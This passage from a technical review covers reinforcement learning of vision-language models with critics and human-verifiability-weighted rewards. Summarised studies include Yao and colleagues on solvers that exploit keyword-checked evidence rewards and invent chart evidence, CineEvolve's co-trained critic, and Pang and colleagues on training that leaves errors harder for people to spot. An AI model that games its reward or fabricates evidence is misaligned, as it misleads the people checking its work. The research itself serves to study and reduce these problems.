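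A trainer can check for this before training by collecting a few hundred of the untrained model's attempts, sorting them by outcome and comparing the critic's scores across outcomes. The check predicted the result correctly in all nine of Luo and colleagues' studies, and they made seven of those predictions in advance. They also found a repair. Before Robometer scored a scene, they redrew it with every object not named in the instruction back in its original place. Success then rose by 14.1 points, while wrong drawers rose by only 1.9. The repair wouldn't work for photographs because it needs a simulator, but the check would, since it only requires someone to sort the answers.

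Adding a check of the visual evidence to the reward doesn't always reduce reward hacking. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, describe solvers that give the right answer about a chart but invent the evidence for it. On another task, they trained solvers of four sizes to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about possibly unsafe images. When they added a reward for visual evidence, which a program checked only by keywords, answers that exploited the reward became more common at every size. For the smallest solver, their share rose from 25.5 to 27.7 percent. On charts, where a VLM checked the evidence, the share fell from 10.0 to 8.5 percent.

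Yao and colleagues conclude that checking visual evidence helps only if the check is reliable. Their comparison doesn't quite establish this, because the tasks differed too. The VLM that checked the evidence on charts also identified exploitation, so the solver may partly have learned what that VLM accepts.

### When the solver's errors change

A critic can become less useful even if the solver never exploits it. Suppose a solver makes 100 misreadings and the critic catches 70. If training removes 80 percent of those 70 and none of the others, 44 misreadings remain, and the critic catches 14 of them. Its detection rate has fallen from 70 to 32 percent, although the critic hasn't changed. The critic's verdicts also overstate the solver's progress, because the number of misreadings it catches has fallen by 80 percent while the total has fallen by only 56 percent.

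New kinds of error can also appear during training. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) describes how language-model agents' mistakes change from coarse to subtle, which makes feedback from a critic trained on the early mistakes redundant or even misleading. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* points out that a solver's ability to use feedback changes too, so advice that was once too difficult to follow may become useful later. Both papers address these changes by training the critic alongside the solver.

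*CineEvolve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) did this with images, though for generated storyboards rather than answers to questions about an image. One VLM has two roles. As the Director, it plans a sequence of film shots and has an image generator draw them. As the Critic, it lists the faulty shots, describes what is wrong and rates how serious it is. A typical fault is a character whose clothes change between shots.

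The training has five rounds, each with three steps:

1. The Critic trains on storyboards with known faults. Its reward depends mostly on how well its descriptions match the known faults, and both missed faults and false alarms lower it.
2. The Director trains on a reward that includes the updated Critic's verdicts.
3. The new Director makes fresh storyboards, and Gemini 3.1 Pro labels their faults. These replace a random half of the Critic's training data.

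By the fifth round, only about a sixteenth of the original data is left.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a version with the Critic fixed after the initial supervised training. The table gives two measures of consistency between shots, one scored by a VLM and one that compares image features without a judge.

| Version | Consistency judged by a VLM | Similarity of characters and objects |
|---|---|---|
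| Supervised training only | 0.795 | 0.622 |
| Reinforcement learning with a fixed Critic | 0.810 | 0.678 |
| Reinforcement learning with ordinary GRPO | 0.835 | 0.718 |
| Full system | 0.889 | 0.759 |

The fixed Critic produced less than half of the full system's improvement on both measures. This fits the idea that a critic must be updated as the model it trains changes, but the fixed Critic lacked all further training, not just the fresh data. Continuing to train the Critic on the old storyboards would have separated the effect of fresh data from the effect of more training. The fresh data also depend on Gemini, so the Critic can learn to identify the Director's new faults only as far as Gemini detects them.

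The weakness in the third row is that GRPO compares revisions only with each other, so the best of several bad revisions gets a positive advantage. If a storyboard scores 0.6 and its four revisions score 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, the first revision gets an advantage of about +1.4 even though it made the storyboard worse. CineEvolve prevents this by giving a positive advantage only to revisions that score higher than the original. It also compares scores with the model's earlier performance. Any solver that learns from revised answers could have the same problem.

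### Errors that people find harder to see

If training removes the errors that are easy to detect, the remaining ones may also be harder for people to notice. Pang, Ye and colleagues studied this in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (November 2026). Their reward depends on whether the answer is correct and on how well people had judged the same item. They use no learned critic, and a fixed model, Qwen3.5-9B, is used only to decide whether an answer matches the reference when the wording differs.

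Their dataset, ITHV, has 2,728 items, each with an image, a question and a reference answer. Some ask the model to judge or correct a claim about the image, and others are multiple-choice or short-answer questions. Sixty-five volunteers judged whether claims matched the images, with five people per item and a limit of 20 seconds. The items fall into three groups:

- **Obvious hallucinations (1,114 items).** At least 80 percent of the people noticed the false claim. One such claim describes a cloudy sky as cloudless.
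- **Elusive hallucinations (715).** At most 40 percent noticed it, or 60 percent did but typically needed more than 12 seconds. In one example, only 20 percent rejected the claim that a boat was wooden.
- **No hallucination (899).** These items discourage a model from rejecting everything.

Pang and colleagues then modified DAPO, the variant of GRPO. Their version, DAPO-V, maximizes the share of correct answers while trying to keep a measure of risk below a set limit. For each item, let a be the share of people who judged it correctly. The risk is the average, over items with known a, of

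(1 − a) · (share of the solver's answers that are wrong).

If the solver is wrong half the time, an item with a = 0.2 contributes 0.4 to this average, and one with a = 0.8 contributes 0.1. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, and a wrong answer earns

−k · (1 − a).

The factor k starts at 0.5, so the penalty for a wrong answer is initially 0.4 on the first item and 0.1 on the second. k rises while the risk is above the limit and falls while the risk is below it. DAPO-V subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Each question has only two possible rewards, so dividing would cancel the difference between a large penalty and a small one.

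The table gives the percentage of correct answers on ITHV's test items.

| Solver | Training | All items | Obvious | Elusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | None | 57.5 | 50.5 | 27.9 |
| | DAPO | 70.0 | 76.6 | 44.5 |
| | DAPO-V | 72.8 | 77.7 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 66.9 | 66.0 | 37.9 |
| | DAPO | 77.8 | 82.6 | 58.9 |
| | DAPO-V | 78.3 | 82.9 | 64.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | None | 60.7 | 53.4 | 32.7 |
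| | DAPO | 77.3 | 80.6 | 56.8 |
| | DAPO-V | 79.0 | 82.0 | 65.1 |

Compared with DAPO, DAPO-V improved accuracy by 5.8 to 9.7 points on elusive items and by 0.3 to 1.4 points on obvious ones. Overall accuracy rose less than these gains imply, so accuracy on items without a hallucination seems to have fallen. If the test items have the same mix as the whole dataset, it fell by about 3.5 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 3 for LLaVA-OneVision and less than 1 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The solvers may have become more likely to reject true claims. LLaVA-OneVision achieved most of its gain on elusive items without the adjustable penalty, scoring 63.8 percent with a fixed weight for difficult items, compared with 56.8 with DAPO and 65.1 with DAPO-V. For both Qwen models, a fixed weight gave slightly higher overall accuracy than DAPO-V but lower accuracy on elusive items.

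Pang and colleagues tested whether people could spot the errors that remained. They had the three versions of LLaVA-OneVision describe the same images and picked 100 false sentences from each version. Ten people then judged whether each sentence matched its image, without knowing which version had written it.

| Training | False sentences detected | Average time per judgement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 12.4 seconds |
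| DAPO | 60.0% | 13.2 seconds |
| DAPO-V | 77.2% | 11.8 seconds |

DAPO made the model more accurate but its remaining errors harder to detect, while DAPO-V made errors easier to detect than before training. Because of the blinding, a general tendency to reject sentences would affect all three versions alike. The exact differences are less certain, because there were only 100 sentences per version and Pang and colleagues give no margins of error. The models were also prompted to make bold guesses about unclear details to produce more false sentences, so the errors may differ from those in ordinary use.

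DAPO training cut LLaVA-OneVision's error rate by 58 percent on obvious items but only 36 percent on elusive ones, so a larger share of the remaining errors were elusive. This could happen without the model learning to hide its errors. A learned critic could have the same effect if it mostly catches errors that people also notice, because training on its verdicts would leave the errors that both the critic and the people checking its work miss. The study doesn't test whether a critic has this effect or whether it could detect the elusive errors. Someone could find out by repeating the human study with solvers trained with and without Perceval.
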